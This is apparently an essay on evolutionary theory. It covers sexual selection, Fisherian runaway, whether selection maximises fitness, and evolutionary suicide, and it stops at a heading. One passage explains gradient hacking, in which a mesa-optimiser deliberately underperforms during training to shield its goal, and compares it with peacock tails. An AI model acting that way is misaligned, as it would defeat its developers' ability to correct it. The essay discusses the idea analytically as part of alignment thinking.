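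The survival of sex doesn't help us choose between the two scores, because cloning does better on both. The cloning female leaves more descendants than her sexual rivals, and her share of the population grows. By either measure, cloning should take over within a few dozen generations, but it hasn't done so in most animals.

Lorec notes that plants often return to asexual reproduction and that animals occasionally do. Some whiptail lizards reproduce without males, and Pando, a stand of aspen trees, is a single clone. Yet such lines have stayed local, and sex has remained the usual method of reproduction for hundreds of millions of years. Sex must therefore bring a benefit large enough, or soon enough, to offset the clones' advantage, which doubles every generation.

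Lorec thinks the benefit of sex is faster adaptation through contests for mates. The older Fisher-Muller model requires only the mixing of genes. *The Talk*, a LessWrong explainer on why sexes exist, describes genetic hitch-hiking. Suppose a bacterium has a harmful mutation that reduces its number of offspring by 2%, and then acquires a helpful one that adds 5%. The combination is still about 3% better than the original, so both mutations spread. An asexual line has no easy way to separate them. Since harmful mutations are much more common than helpful ones, such lines can accumulate damage that they cannot shed, which biologists call Muller's ratchet. A sexual parent passes on a random half of its genes, so some of its young inherit the helpful mutation without the harmful one.

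Mixing also allows two helpful mutations that arose in different individuals to combine in one descendant. In an asexual population, the two lines compete until one drives out the other, and the surviving line gains the lost mutation only if it occurs again.

Lorec spends more time on W. D. Hamilton's theory, in which sex helps hosts keep up with fast-evolving parasites. Lorec objects that the first organisms must have been asexual and that parasites didn't wipe them out. But those organisms were presumably small and bred quickly, so parasites would not have had the speed advantage they have over an elephant. Lorec also asks why females' choice of mates should produce resistance better than survival alone does. But Hamilton's theory doesn't depend on mate choice, because shuffling genes at random is enough to produce young with combinations that the local parasites have not yet adapted to.

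Under both theories, sex would be advantageous even if every animal mated at random, so the persistence of sex is weak evidence for self-play. A better test would compare sexual populations that differ in how hard their members compete for mates.

### How a preference can run away

Whether such competition is useful depends on which traits it favours. Ronald Fisher described a process in which it may favour traits of little use. Suppose some peahens prefer males with longer tails, perhaps because a long tail once indicated good health, or perhaps by chance. A hen who mates with a long-tailed male tends to have long-tailed sons, and those sons attract other hens with the same taste. Her chicks tend to inherit the father's alleles for a long tail and the mother's alleles for preferring one. Whenever hens' choices make the tail alleles more common, the preference alleles become more common too,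 so the next generation of hens is choosier still. This process, called Fisherian runaway, stops when the tail harms males' survival enough to offset the extra matings it brings.

Some invented numbers illustrate the contest. Suppose 1,000 hens mate once each and 1,000 male chicks hatch. Every short-tailed chick survives to breed, but only 80% of long-tailed chicks do. Hens are 1.5 times as likely to choose a long-tailed male. While long tails are rare, a long-tailed chick can expect 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 matings, compared with about 1 for a short-tailed chick, so long tails spread. Once every male has a long tail, the 800 survivors share the same 1,000 matings, or 1.25 each, and the average per chick hatched returns to 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The average male has gained no matings, and 200 of every 1,000 male chicks now die before they can breed.

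An account based on descendants explains this case equally well, although the case looks like selection for share and is the sort Lorec has in mind, because at every step the long-tailed males left more offspring than the short-tailed ones. Their advantage came from taking matings from rivals, so it vanished when no short-tailed males were left.

Some readers doubt that the feedback exists. One commenter on *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?*, a 2022 LessWrong post, imagined a trait whose best value for survival is 0, in a population where the other sex currently prefers 0.5. A parent who wants attractive offspring should choose a mate at 0.5, and a parent who also wants them to survive should choose one slightly lower. If everyone does so, the preferred value moves back towards 0, which is negative feedback, the opposite of runaway.

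In reply, the post's author suggested two ways in which runaway could still happen. Males who survive with a large tail may be fitter on average, in which case a preference for larger tails remains useful. Alternatively, the preference may have enough momentum to last for several generations after the tail has become a net burden, though the author conceded that this effect would be temporary.

The commenter's model also leaves out two parts of Fisher's process. It assumes that everyone prefers a particular value of the trait, whereas runaway involves an open-ended preference for more of it. *Evolutionary wanderlust* (Miller and Todd, 1993) calls this a directional mate preference. If the preference is for tails "longer than the others", the preferred length increases as tails grow. The model also treats parents as if they worked out the best choice afresh in each generation. In Fisher's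 process the preference is inherited, and it spreads partly because it is inherited together with the alleles for the trait. These points show that runaway is possible, but not how often it happens or how far it goes.

Another commenter suggested why hens might do well to choose a long tail even when it is a handicap. A male who has survived despite a huge tail probably has good alleles for agility and finding food. His daughters can inherit those alleles without growing the tail, so a hen who mates with him gains through her daughters whatever happens to her sons. Contests for mates should be good for the population if most preferences work this way, but should waste its resources if most are arbitrary.

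### Whether competition for mates helps a population

Experimental evidence tends to favour the view that competition for mates benefits a population. In 2015 Lumley and colleagues reported on flour beetles that they had bred for years under either strong or weak competition for mates. They then mated brothers with sisters over many generations, which exposes harmful mutations that are normally hidden. Families from the strongly competing populations lasted longer before dying out, as expected if competition had kept males with many harmful mutations from breeding.

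A 2019 meta-analysis by Cally and colleagues combined many similar experiments. On average, sexual selection improved traits connected with survival and reproduction. The effect was weaker for direct measures of how a population fares, such as extinction, and those measures matter most here.

Fossil evidence suggests the opposite. In 2018 Martins and colleagues studied extinct ostracods, tiny crustaceans with hinged shells that fossilise well. In some species the males' shells differed markedly from the females', which indicates that males put a lot of their resources into reproduction. Those species went extinct much faster than species in which the sexes looked alike.

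These findings are compatible. The beetles lived in a laboratory with a steady supply of food, and the danger they faced was inbreeding. The ostracods lived in seas that changed over millions of years, where males that put more into mating had less for everything else. A fossil comparison is also weaker evidence about causes than an experiment, because species with very different males and females may have differed in other ways that made them vulnerable. Competition for mates might well remove harmful mutations and still leave a species badly prepared for a change in its surroundings.

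*Sexual Selection as a Mechanism of Evolutionary Information Preservation*, a 2026 preprint, simulates male traits and female preferences evolving together through periods when the environment favours certain traits and periods when it doesn't. When females were at all choosy, the population kept previously useful traits much better than it did with random mating, and the preferences outlasted the traits. Such a population could respond more quickly if the old conditions came back.

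This would be a benefit of sexual selection, but a different one from Lorec's, because it comes from preserving old solutions, whereas self-play is supposed to find new ones. The simulation also measures how well traits persist, and persistence is useful only if the old conditions return. A preference that preserves a trait from a vanished environment could just as easily be a burden, which may be closer to what happened to the ostracods.

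All these studies compare stronger with weaker sexual selection, or choosy with random mating. They can't show whether competition for share is a product of sex, since that would take a comparison with asexual species. They do undermine any simple version of the self-play theory, in which more competition for mates reliably improves adaptation.

### Whether sexual selection is a mesa-optimiser

Lorec claims that natural selection created sexual selection, which then became the stronger process in animals for hundreds of millions of years, at least until humans appeared. In this account, natural selection favours organisms that survive and leave many offspring, while sexual selection favours those with the largest share of the breeding pool over some number of generations. Sexual selection would therefore be a mesa-optimiser with a different goal from the process that produced it.

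Hubinger and colleagues' definition is stricter than this, since it requires an internal search guided by a represented objective. Sexual selection is a pattern in which some individuals get more or better mates than others. The nearest thing in it to an internal search is a peahen comparing several males and picking one. She may count as a very modest optimiser, but she judges the males by their tails. Lorec's proposed goal, a larger share of the gene pool, isn't represented in her brain or anywhere else in the population.

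Lorec could reply that natural selection has no represented objective either, and that Hubinger and colleagues still use it as their example of a base optimiser. That would be a fair point, since the comparison with evolution is loose, but even a looser standard requires the inner process to be distinct from the outer one, as a trained network is distinct from the algorithm that trained it. Natural and sexual selection are hard to separate like this. A male who dies young and a male who never finds a mate both leave no offspring, so a geneticist records zero for each. Lorec acknowledges that modern biologists see it this way, and remarks that on their view natural selection in a sexual species is just a special case of sexual selection.

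The claim is stronger if the outer process is competition between lineages, which differ in whether they reproduce sexually and in how choosy their females are. Selection among lineages would preserve certain mating systems, and the mating system within each surviving lineage would then influence which individuals reproduce. On this reading, Lorec has an outer and an inner process with different effects, though the inner process is still not a search for anything.

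Lorec also adds a requirement to the definition, that a mesa-optimiser should have moved away from its outer optimiser in a direction that looks to us like alienation, and comments that the boundary of the term "optimiser" is poorly defined at present. That is true, but an extra requirement can only exclude candidates, so it can't admit one that lacks an internal search.

*Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?* addressed a narrower question in 2022 and concluded that Fisherian runaway is not gradient hacking. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical failure in which a mesa-optimiser interferes with its own training to protect its goal. Engineers usually train AI systems by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, each in a direction that seems to improve the score. A mesa-optimiser might deliberately perform worse whenever an adjustment threatened its goal, so that the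 adjustment looked like a mistake and training moved away from it.

Runaway selection has a similar effect on peacocks. A male with a slightly smaller tail would be more agile and need less food, but he would also attract fewer hens, so selection acts against each small step towards a better body. *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?* rejects the label "gradient hacking" because no agent chose large tails in order to protect them. The hens' preference may have started by accident, and the process can exaggerate harmless traits as readily as harmful ones. By the same reasoning, runaway selection, the most striking thing that sexual selection does, isn't a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

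The peacock's lesson for AI, according to the post, is that a process that improves by small steps can get stuck on a poor proxy for what it was selecting, even with no scheming agent inside it. How far this applies to AI is uncertain. Gradient descent adjusts a single system, so it has no population to sustain a shared preference, as peahens do, and the post expresses doubt that it gets trapped as badly as evolution does.

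## The view that selection maximises no quantity at all

The share view and Lorec's view both hold that selection optimises some quantity, though they disagree about which. Many population geneticists doubt that selection optimises any quantity. Most ecologists who study animal behaviour assume that it does, and a standard textbook in their field teaches that natural selection should design individuals to maximise their fitness. In *Natural Selection and the Maximization of Fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch asks whether the geneticists' theory supports the ecologists' assumption.

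### Four meanings of "maximise"

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright described evolution as a walk across a landscape. Each spot on the map stands for a population with particular allele shares, and the height of the ground is that population's mean fitness. Selection pushes the population uphill until it reaches a peak, though perhaps only the nearest one. (The height has to be absolute fitness, or fitness against some fixed standard, because a map of mean relative fitness would be flat.)

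Wright's picture combines two independent claims, one about where populations stop and one about which way they move. A population might always climb but stop halfway up a slope, or every peak might be a place where a population would stop, even though selection seldom takes one there.

Ecologists usually have individuals in mind. They list what an animal could feasibly do and ask which option would leave it the most offspring, much as an economist asks what a shopper on a fixed budget would buy. The idea is that selection leaves animals behaving as if they had calculated the best option, though nobody supposes that they do. This claim too can be about equilibria or about the direction of change, which gives Birch four versions.

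| | Where populations come to rest | Which way selection moves them |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | A population is stable exactly when its mean fitness is at a maximum | Selection raises mean fitness |
| Fitness of each individual | A population is stable exactly when every individual has the best feasible trait | Selection moves the population towards that state |

Birch argues in a companion paper, *Fitness maximization*, that none of the four claims implies any of the others. Sickle-cell anaemia shows how much the two rows can differ.

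### A best type that cannot breed true

People carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. Where malaria is common, a person with one sickle-cell allele and one ordinary allele resists the disease. A person with two ordinary alleles doesn't, and a person with two sickle-cell alleles has severe anaemia. An individual with two different alleles of a gene is called a heterozygote, so geneticists call this heterozygote advantage.

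Suppose fitness is 1 for heterozygotes, 0.9 for people with two ordinary alleles and 0.2 for people with two sickle-cell alleles (the numbers are invented). Let $q$ be the sickle-cell allele's share. Under random mating, the shares stop changing when copies of both alleles do equally well on average:

$$0.9(1-q) + q = (1-q) + 0.2q$$

The solution is $q = 1/9$, or about 11%. At that frequency, 79% of people have two ordinary alleles, 20% have one of each and 1% have two sickle-cell alleles. Mean fitness is 0.911, the highest possible with these two alleles under random mating. The population is therefore on one of Wright's peaks, even though four people in five lack the best available trait.

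Selection can't fix this because the best type, the heterozygote, doesn't breed true. When two heterozygotes have children, on average only half the children are heterozygotes. If everyone started as a heterozygote, mean fitness would fall from 1 in the first generation to 0.775 in the next, when half of newborns would be resistant and a quarter would be anaemic. Selection would then raise the mean to 0.911 while reducing the resistant heterozygotes, still the fittest type, from 50% of newborns to 20%.

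### How mean fitness can fall

The sickle-cell model is one of a small family of models in which Wright's picture of mean fitness is exactly right. These models have one gene, random mating and constant fitnesses, and their genotypes differ only in survival. Without those conditions, the picture is not guaranteed to hold.

In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran studied the standard model with two genes. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists Moran's three negative results. Mean fitness doesn't depend on allele shares alone, so there is no single landscape over those shares to climb. The equilibria are not, in general, stationary points of mean fitness. Mean fitness may also fall from one generation to the next.

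A simpler case than Moran's, with organisms that carry one copy of each gene, shows how mean fitness can fall. One gene has alleles A and a, and the other has B and b. AB organisms have a fitness of 1.2 and ab organisms a fitness of 1, but the mixtures Ab and aB have a fitness of only 0.5. The population begins half AB and half ab, with a mean fitness of 1.1. AB organisms leave more offspring, so selection raises A's share from 50% to 54.5%. But about half of all matings are between AB and ab, and half of the young from those matings are mixtures. About a quarter of the next generation therefore has a fitness of 0.5, and mean fitness drops to 0.96. It falls again, to 0.93, before AB becomes common enough to raise it.

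Mating only reshuffles alleles into new combinations, so selection alone caused the change in allele shares. Selection favours an allele based on how well its present carriers survive and reproduce, whatever combinations it ends up in later.

A population can improve steadily in some respect even when its mean fitness does not. *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models* (Hastings, 1987) studies a class of symmetric two-gene models in which selection favours an intermediate value of a trait. The average trait value always moved towards this optimum, although mean fitness did not change steadily in one direction.

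Frequency-dependent selection is a bigger problem for the idea that selection maximises something, and it can arise with simple genetics. In the hawk-dove game, animals compete for a resource. Hawks fight for it, while doves share it with other doves and give way to hawks. *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen, 2018) uses a version in which each animal starts with a baseline of 5 offspring. Winning the resource raises that number by 2.5, and losing a fight reduces it by 5. Two doves therefore gain 1.25 each, a hawk facing a dove gains the full 2.5, and two hawks lose an average of 1.25 each.

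In a population of doves, every animal has 6.25 offspring. A lone hawk has 7.5, so hawks spread until they are half the population, where both types have 5.625. Selection has cut the average number of offspring by a tenth, and if hawks became rarer, it would bring them back. (If crowding later holds the population to a fixed size, these are offspring before the crowding takes effect.)

Selection can even lead a population to a trait value at which fitness is at a minimum. Suppose most seeds in a habitat are medium-sized and birds compete mainly with birds whose beaks are like their own. Selection may bring the population to a medium beak, because medium seeds are the most plentiful food. Once every bird has a medium beak, those seeds run short, and a bird with a slightly larger or smaller beak does better than its neighbours. Biologists call such a state an evolutionary branching point, because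 the population may then split into two types.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

These results seem to contradict Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, but George Price worked out in 1972 that the theorem covers only part of the change in mean fitness. The theorem, which Fisher published in 1930, equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how widely a set of numbers is spread and can't be negative, so many readers concluded that selection never lowers mean fitness. Yet Fisher himself constructed an example in which it fell.

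Another of Grafen's examples, taken from Warren Ewens and Sabin Lessard, makes the theorem easier to follow. In a population, 20% of individuals have two copies of an allele and average 1.2 offspring, 40% have one copy and average 1, and 40% have none and average 0.9. The mean for the whole population is 1.

We can fit the straight line that best predicts offspring from the number of copies of the allele, giving more weight to more common genotypes. The line rises by 0.143 offspring per copy, a slope Fisher called the allele's average effect. The additive genetic variance is the variance of the line's predictions, which here is 0.0114.

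Selection raises the allele's share from 40% to 44%, so the average individual in the next generation has 0.88 copies instead of 0.8. If each copy still added 0.143 offspring, the extra 0.08 copies would raise mean fitness by 0.08 × 0.143, which is again 0.0114.

The two results agree because of how the line is drawn. Let $x$ be an individual's number of copies. The slope of the best line, $b$, is the covariance of $W$ and $x$ (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of $x$. Selection changes the average number of copies by that same covariance divided by $\overline{W}$. Multiplying this change by the slope gives

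$$\Delta_{\text{sel}}\overline{W} = b \times \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W,x)}{\overline{W}} = \frac{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\overline{W}} = \frac{V_A}{\overline{W}}$$

where $V_A$ is the additive genetic variance in fitness. In the example $\overline{W}$ is 1, so the division makes no difference. Fisher's own version was for continuous time and has no divisor. The result also holds for any number of genes and any pattern of mating.

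The theorem holds so widely because it covers only part of the change in mean fitness. In the example, mean fitness rises by 0.0074 if the organisms mate at random and by 0.0220 if they fertilise themselves. The theorem's part is 0.0114 in both cases, and the difference between that and the total comes from how mating distributes the alleles among genotypes. Ewens therefore reads the theorem as isolating the part of the change that a biologist can calculate without knowing who mates with whom.

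Fisher attributed the remainder to changes in the environment, usually for the worse. He used "environment" very broadly, to include crowding and even the other genes that an allele occurs with.

### A gain that crowding cancels

Lively (2012), in *Feedbacks between ecology and evolution*, follows both parts of the change through an episode of selection from start to finish. The organism in the model lives for one year. Each individual of the established type leaves $3 - 0.0002N$ offspring when the population size is $N$. A new allele makes its carriers less fertile but less sensitive to crowding. Individuals with two copies leave $2.25 - 0.0001N$ offspring, and those with one copy leave a number exactly halfway between the other two.

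| Population size | Offspring, established type | Offspring, new type |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly zero | 3 | 2.25 |
| 7,500 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 12,500 | 0.5 | 1 |

The population starts at 10,000, where the established type just replaces itself. The new type leaves 1.25 offspring at that size, so its allele spreads and the population grows. As the population grows, the established type's disadvantage, in Lively's measure, rises from 20% to 50%, so the allele takes over faster than it would if lack of space held the population at 10,000. The population stops growing at 12,500, by which time every individual has the new allele and leaves one offspring.

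Mean fitness starts and ends at 1, and by Lively's equations it rises only about 1% above that in between. When the allele makes up half of all copies, for instance, the population is about 10,800. In that generation, selection adds about 0.013 to mean fitness, and crowding from roughly 90 more organisms reduces it by about the same amount.

Fisher expected this, and wrote that a species would keep any advantage it gained as a larger population, while its average growth rate stayed close to zero. Lively's model, in which the population ends up a quarter larger, therefore fits Lorec's view better than the view that selection maximises mean fitness. But that growth depends on the new type being able to live at higher densities, and selection for hawks has no such effect.

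### Individuals that seem to maximise

This need not matter to an ecologist who only wants to know what individual animals will do. When half the population are hawks, no animal can gain by switching, because both types have 5.625 offspring. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each animal is doing as well as it can given what the others are doing, even though mean fitness is lower than in a population of doves.

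That leaves genetic obstacles like the one in the sickle-cell example. Hammerstein (1996), in *Darwinian adaptation, population genetics and the streetcar theory of evolution*, argues that they are temporary. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops before the end of the line. The details of inheritance determine the early stops, and at each one a new mutation may get the population moving again. The population can stay for good only at the final stop, a Nash equilibrium, where no feasible mutant does better.

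The sickle-cell population is at an early stop. Suppose a mutation produced an allele that gave resistance in one or two copies and never caused anaemia. Its carriers would have a fitness of 1 in a population averaging 0.911, an advantage of nearly 10%, and the allele would tend to spread. The argument is convincing about where the final stop is, but a population may not reach it, because the right mutation has to occur and malaria has to stay common for long enough. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who developed related models, expected populations in a newly colonised habitat to be near one of the early stops.

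Alan Grafen wanted a result that didn't rely on helpful mutations. His Formal Darwinism project connects two pieces of mathematics. One is an equation of Price's, in which the change in the average of any inherited score equals the covariance between that score and individuals' numbers of offspring, divided by the mean number. The other is the economist's way of describing a choice, as a list of options and a quantity to make as large as possible. The options are the feasible traits, and the quantity is an individual's expected relative fitness. (Absolute fitness would pick out the same trait.)

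Grafen proved four links between them:

- If every individual has the best feasible trait, selection has no differences to act on, and no other feasible trait would spread if it appeared.
- If all individuals fall equally short of the best, selection again has no differences to act on, but a better trait would spread if it appeared.
- If individuals differ in fitness, the change in each allele's share equals its covariance with relative fitness.
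- If selection has no differences to act on and no feasible trait could spread, every individual already has the best one.

The proofs require very little knowledge of genetics, which is their great attraction, since ecologists seldom know which genes underlie an animal's behaviour. They assume that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair and that all individuals face the same problem. At first they also excluded social behaviour, but in 2006 Grafen extended them to cover it, with inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximise. Frequency dependence is harder to include. Andy Gardner and John Welch suggested treating the rest of the population's behaviour as part of the environment, but then the best trait can change every generation.

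Birch accepts the proofs but objects that they don't refer to stable populations, and ecologists need to know about stability. In the sickle-cell example, allele shares are stable at 11%, yet people still differ in fitness, and a better trait would spread if it could be inherited. In the population made up entirely of heterozygotes, everyone has the best available trait, so selection has no differences to act on, yet one round of mating produces homozygotes again. Grafen had pointed out both difficulties himself, and conceded that the way his links hold despite them seems "to contain an element of evasion".

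The links don't establish a direction of change either. Suppose that type A does well among Bs, B among Cs, and C among As, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each type spreads in turn and then gives way to the next, and all four links can hold in every generation of the cycle. Biologists have found such contests in nature, but the links don't show how common they are.

Birch is more sympathetic in the companion paper. Grafen may have defined a different kind of equilibrium, one in which everyone's trait must be the best available. The claim about individuals is then true, but whether evolution tends to reach such equilibria is still an open question.

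### Improvement without a maximum

In his 2018 paper Grafen sets maximisation aside and uses Fisher's theorem to defend the more modest claim that selection improves fitness. Birch had argued that the theorem doesn't isolate what selection does, because selection also affects the part of the change in fitness that the theorem leaves out. As an allele spreads, it changes how crowded the population is, how many hawks an animal will meet and which other alleles it is likely to be paired with, and so changes how much each copy affects fitness.

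Philosophers and biologists have tried to rescue the theorem by restricting it to selection in a constant environment, in Fisher's broad sense of "environment". *Natural Selection and the Maximization of Fitness* rejects this restriction as empty because, wherever genes interact or fitness depends on how common a type is, selection changes that environment by changing allele shares.

Grafen replies that the parts left out shouldn't count as selection. He divides the remainder in two. The first part comes from reshuffling alleles into new genotypes. To show that this isn't selection, he imagines that the three genotypes in the earlier example differ in height but all leave the same number of offspring. If their heights are 1.2, 1 and 0.9 units, random mating lowers the average height by 0.004 units in the next generation and self-fertilisation raises it by 0.010. Selection can't be responsible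 for either change, because the genotypes don't differ in fitness. The theorem's part of the change is zero here, as a measure of selection should be.

The second part comes from changes in each genotype's fitness, such as those caused by crowding or by the spread of hawks. Grafen excludes these changes because they take effect in the next generation, and selection can't act on future effects. He also considers a population that crowding holds at a constant size. Its mean fitness is 1 every year, so the total change is always zero, even though useful alleles spread exactly as fast as before. The total change therefore doesn't show whether selection is acting.

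Grafen is persuasive about reshuffling. He argues that even in the two-gene example selection was improving fitness, and that mating then lowered it by reshuffling the genes. His treatment of changes in the fitness of genotypes is more debatable. A dove has fewer offspring because hawks have spread, and selection caused that spread, so it is odd to say that selection had no part in the loss. Grafen and Birch agree about the numbers, but they differ over which consequences to attribute to selection.

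Even on Grafen's terms, the improvements need not add up to a lasting rise in mean fitness. In Lively's model, selection's contributions over the whole takeover total about a third of an offspring per individual, yet mean fitness ends where it began, because each generation's gain is measured from a new starting point. Price complained in 1972 about this shifting standard of fitness. Grafen answers that the standard ought to shift, because a new competitor or disease changes what counts as good design. That view is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the idea of a fixed quantity that selection drives towards a maximum.

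### Maximisation one trait at a time

Some traits do look optimised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of how parents divide their effort between sons and daughters, which W. D. Hamilton analysed in 1967. In a simple version of his model, two female wasps each lay 100 eggs in the same place, and the young mate with one another before the daughters fly off. Each mother's score is the number of her daughters plus the number of matings her sons obtain. If each lays 25 sons and 75 daughters, each scores 75 + 75 = 150. A mother who switches to 50 sons scores about 133, and one who switches to 10 scores about 137, so neither can gain by laying more sons or fewer.

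Both mothers would do better with only 5 sons each, scoring 190 apiece, because a few males can mate with every female. But either could then raise her own score to about 217 by going back to 25 sons, so they wouldn't stay at 5. When both have 25, each mother is maximising her own score given what the other does, but the average score is well below what it could be. For selection to have produced this behaviour in a real species, mothers must be able to control the sex of their young, the alleles involved must not keep the fittest type from becoming universal, as the sickle-cell alleles do, and families must have mated like this for many generations.

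Birch wants biologists to look for conditions like these. Sceptics usually argue that maximisation must be rare because selection maximises fitness only under special conditions, which natural populations rarely meet. Birch suggests also reasoning from the trait back to the conditions. If a trait is close to the best available, one explanation is that the special conditions held while it was evolving, and biologists can check whether they did.

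Ecologists can therefore keep using what Grafen has called the phenotypic gambit, which is to bet that they can work out how a trait evolved without knowing its genetics. Birch thinks the bet is a good way to come up with hypotheses. If the wasp model correctly predicted the proportion of sons, he would have reason to take it seriously, but he wouldn't count its explanation as knowledge until someone had worked out the trait's genetics and found that they allowed it.

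## Whether a winning gene can shrink its own population

When both wasp mothers lay 25 sons, each does worse than if both laid only 5, but their population survives. In worse cases, an allele can gain share in every generation while the number of its copies falls, because its spread harms everyone, including its carriers. Trees competing for light show how this might start. A tree slightly taller than its neighbours gets more sun, but once all the trees are tall, none gets more than before and they all have to grow longer trunks.

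Suppose that allele A has a share $p$ of an asexual population, and that the absolute fitnesses of A and its rival, a, are

$$W_A = 1.1(1 - 0.3p), \qquad W_a = 1 - 0.3p$$

The factor in brackets represents the harm that A's spread does to everybody, and the 1.1 is an advantage that only A's carriers have. A's carriers always leave 10% more offspring than their rivals, so A always gains share. While A is rare, each carrier leaves about 1.1 offspring. Once $p$ passes about 0.30, the harm outweighs the advantage, and each carrier leaves fewer than one. When everyone carries A, mean fitness is 0.77.

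Here is what happens to a population of 10,000 that starts with 100 carriers of A.

| Generation | A's share | Copies of A | Copies of a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 6% | 569 | 8,367 | 8,936 |
| 40 | 31% | 1,452 | 3,175 | 4,627 |
| 60 | 75% | 303 | 98 | 401 |
| 80 | 95% | about 5 | fewer than 1 | about 5 |

For the first 40 generations, A increases in both number and share. After that its share keeps rising while its number falls, and by generation 80 it has far fewer copies than it started with. If A had never appeared, each carrier of the rival allele would have left exactly one offspring and the population would have stayed at 10,000. Share and number can therefore change in opposite directions, and when they do, the allele that gains share takes over.

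In every generation, A's carriers leave more offspring than their rivals, so A spreads. The example is therefore consistent with the modest claim that selection favours whichever available allele leaves more copies under present conditions. But because A's line eventually dies out, the example contradicts the stronger claim, closer to Lorec's, that selection favours the alleles with the most descendants in the end.

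### How crowding can stop the decline

The example leaves out crowding, and a shrinking population usually has more food and space for each survivor. Suppose both types' offspring numbers are also multiplied by $1.5 - 0.00005N$, where $N$ is the population size. This factor is 1 when the population is 10,000 and rises towards 1.5 as the population falls towards zero. Once everyone carries A, the population shrinks until the factor reaches 1/0.77, or about 1.3, and then stays at about 4,000.

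A has now grown from 100 copies to about 4,000, so it has gained by both measures even though the population has lost more than half its members. A population that shrinks under selection is therefore a counterexample to the descendants view only if the winning gene itself ends up with fewer copies.

Whether that happens depends on how much the survivors gain from the extra room. If the crowding factor could rise only to 1.25, a carrier of A in a nearly empty habitat would leave 0.77 × 1.25, or about 0.96, offspring, and the population would still die out. The result also depends on the harm being tied to A's share of the population, which stays at 100% however few carriers are left. If the harm came instead from a poison that built up with the number of carriers, it would weaken as they died off.

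### Evolutionary suicide

Darwin wrote in 1859 that natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". Biologists now call it evolutionary suicide when selection drives a viable population extinct. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013) recount in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* that theorists found most of the known examples in mathematical models from the 1990s onwards.

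Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, note that evolutionary suicide requires a discontinuous transition to extinction, in which a tiny further change in a trait takes the population from a healthy size to zero. If the population instead shrank smoothly towards zero as the trait evolved, the habitat would be almost empty just before extinction. A mutant with a slightly more extreme trait, one that couldn't sustain itself even in an empty habitat, would then fail to spread, so evolution by small steps would stop short of extinction.

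A population can collapse suddenly when its species has trouble growing at low density, perhaps because its members can't find mates or defend themselves as a group. Ecologists call this poor growth at low density an Allee effect. If the effect is strong enough, a population that falls below a certain density can't recover.

Parvinen and Dieckmann's first model has consumers that eat a resource with such a threshold. A rare mutant consumer with harvesting intensity $s'$ grows at the rate

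$$e s' \overline{N} - m - \tilde{m}\overline{C}$$

where $\overline{N}$ and $\overline{C}$ are the average densities of the resource and the existing consumers, $e$ is the efficiency with which consumers turn food into young, $m$ is their ordinary death rate and $\tilde{m}$ measures deaths from competition among them. The rate always rises with $s'$, so selection always favours greedier consumers. At moderate intensities, consumers and resource can settle into a balance. As greed increases, the balance point and the tipping point move closer together until they meet and vanish, and the next increase takes both species to extinction.

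Parvinen and Dieckmann then remove the deaths from competition by setting $\tilde{m}$ to zero. The consumer that harvests hardest now wins under any conditions, so selection always maximises the same quantity, $s$. Biologists call this optimising selection and had the impression that it could not destroy a population. The two species now avoid the first kind of collapse, but their numbers begin to swing up and down, and the swings eventually carry the resource below the density from which it can recover. In the illustration, that threshold is 0.125, and the resource settles at a density of 1 when nothing eats it. In a second model, selection also drives the population extinct, even though the types' relative advantages don't depend on how common each type is.

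Selection maximises harvesting intensity here, even to the point where no one leaves any descendants. This makes it hard to argue that selection must maximise descendants because it maximises something.

Prey can also evolve to extinction by becoming too cautious. Vitale and Kisdi (2018), in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, re-examine a 1994 model by Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams. Prey that forage more produce more young but also meet more predators, so natural selection favours foraging less when the danger is great. The predators then catch fewer prey and spend less time eating them, so more predators are hunting at any moment. This raises the danger to each prey animal, and selection favours still more caution. The birth rate falls along with foraging, until the population crosses its threshold and crashes.

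For this to happen, predators must be numerous enough and each catch must occupy them for a while. Otherwise, prey would be in no more danger in a sparser population. The predators must also have something else to eat, because predators that depended wholly on this prey would decline with it, easing the pressure on it. Even where a tipping point exists, selection may push the trait away from it, and in some of Vitale and Kisdi's examples the outcome depends on the trait's starting value. These models show that selection can destroy a population under known conditions, but not how often real populations meet those conditions.

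### Bacteria that cheat

Experiments with the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* show something similar. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a structure called a fruiting body. A small minority become spores, and the rest die or remain ordinary rod-shaped cells. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes mutants, called cheaters, that produce few spores on their own but proportionally more than cooperative cells do when the two are mixed.

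Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed cheaters with normal, cooperating cells and put the mixtures through several cycles of starvation, spore formation and germination. In some mixtures the cheaters persisted. In others they drove themselves extinct, and cheaters that became common enough could drive the whole population extinct. This is probably because cheaters need cooperators to make spores, but displace them as they spread.

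This experiment is the section's best evidence against the stronger descendants claim, because researchers watched the populations crash. It also shows competition for share without sex, since these bacteria reproduce by dividing. But the experimenters kept the populations in a laboratory and chose the starvation schedule. In soil, nearby cooperative groups might survive and spread into the space left by a collapsed group, so the effect on the species would depend on how local the competition was.

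Natural strains, as well as laboratory mutants, can reduce a population in this way. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, took nine natural strains from distant places, all good at forming spores, and made them compete in every possible pair. In most pairs each strain harmed the other, and total spore production fell, sometimes to zero. Which strain won depended mainly on how the two responded to being mixed, so the number of spores a strain could make alone was a poor guide to whether it would win.

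### The Trojan gene

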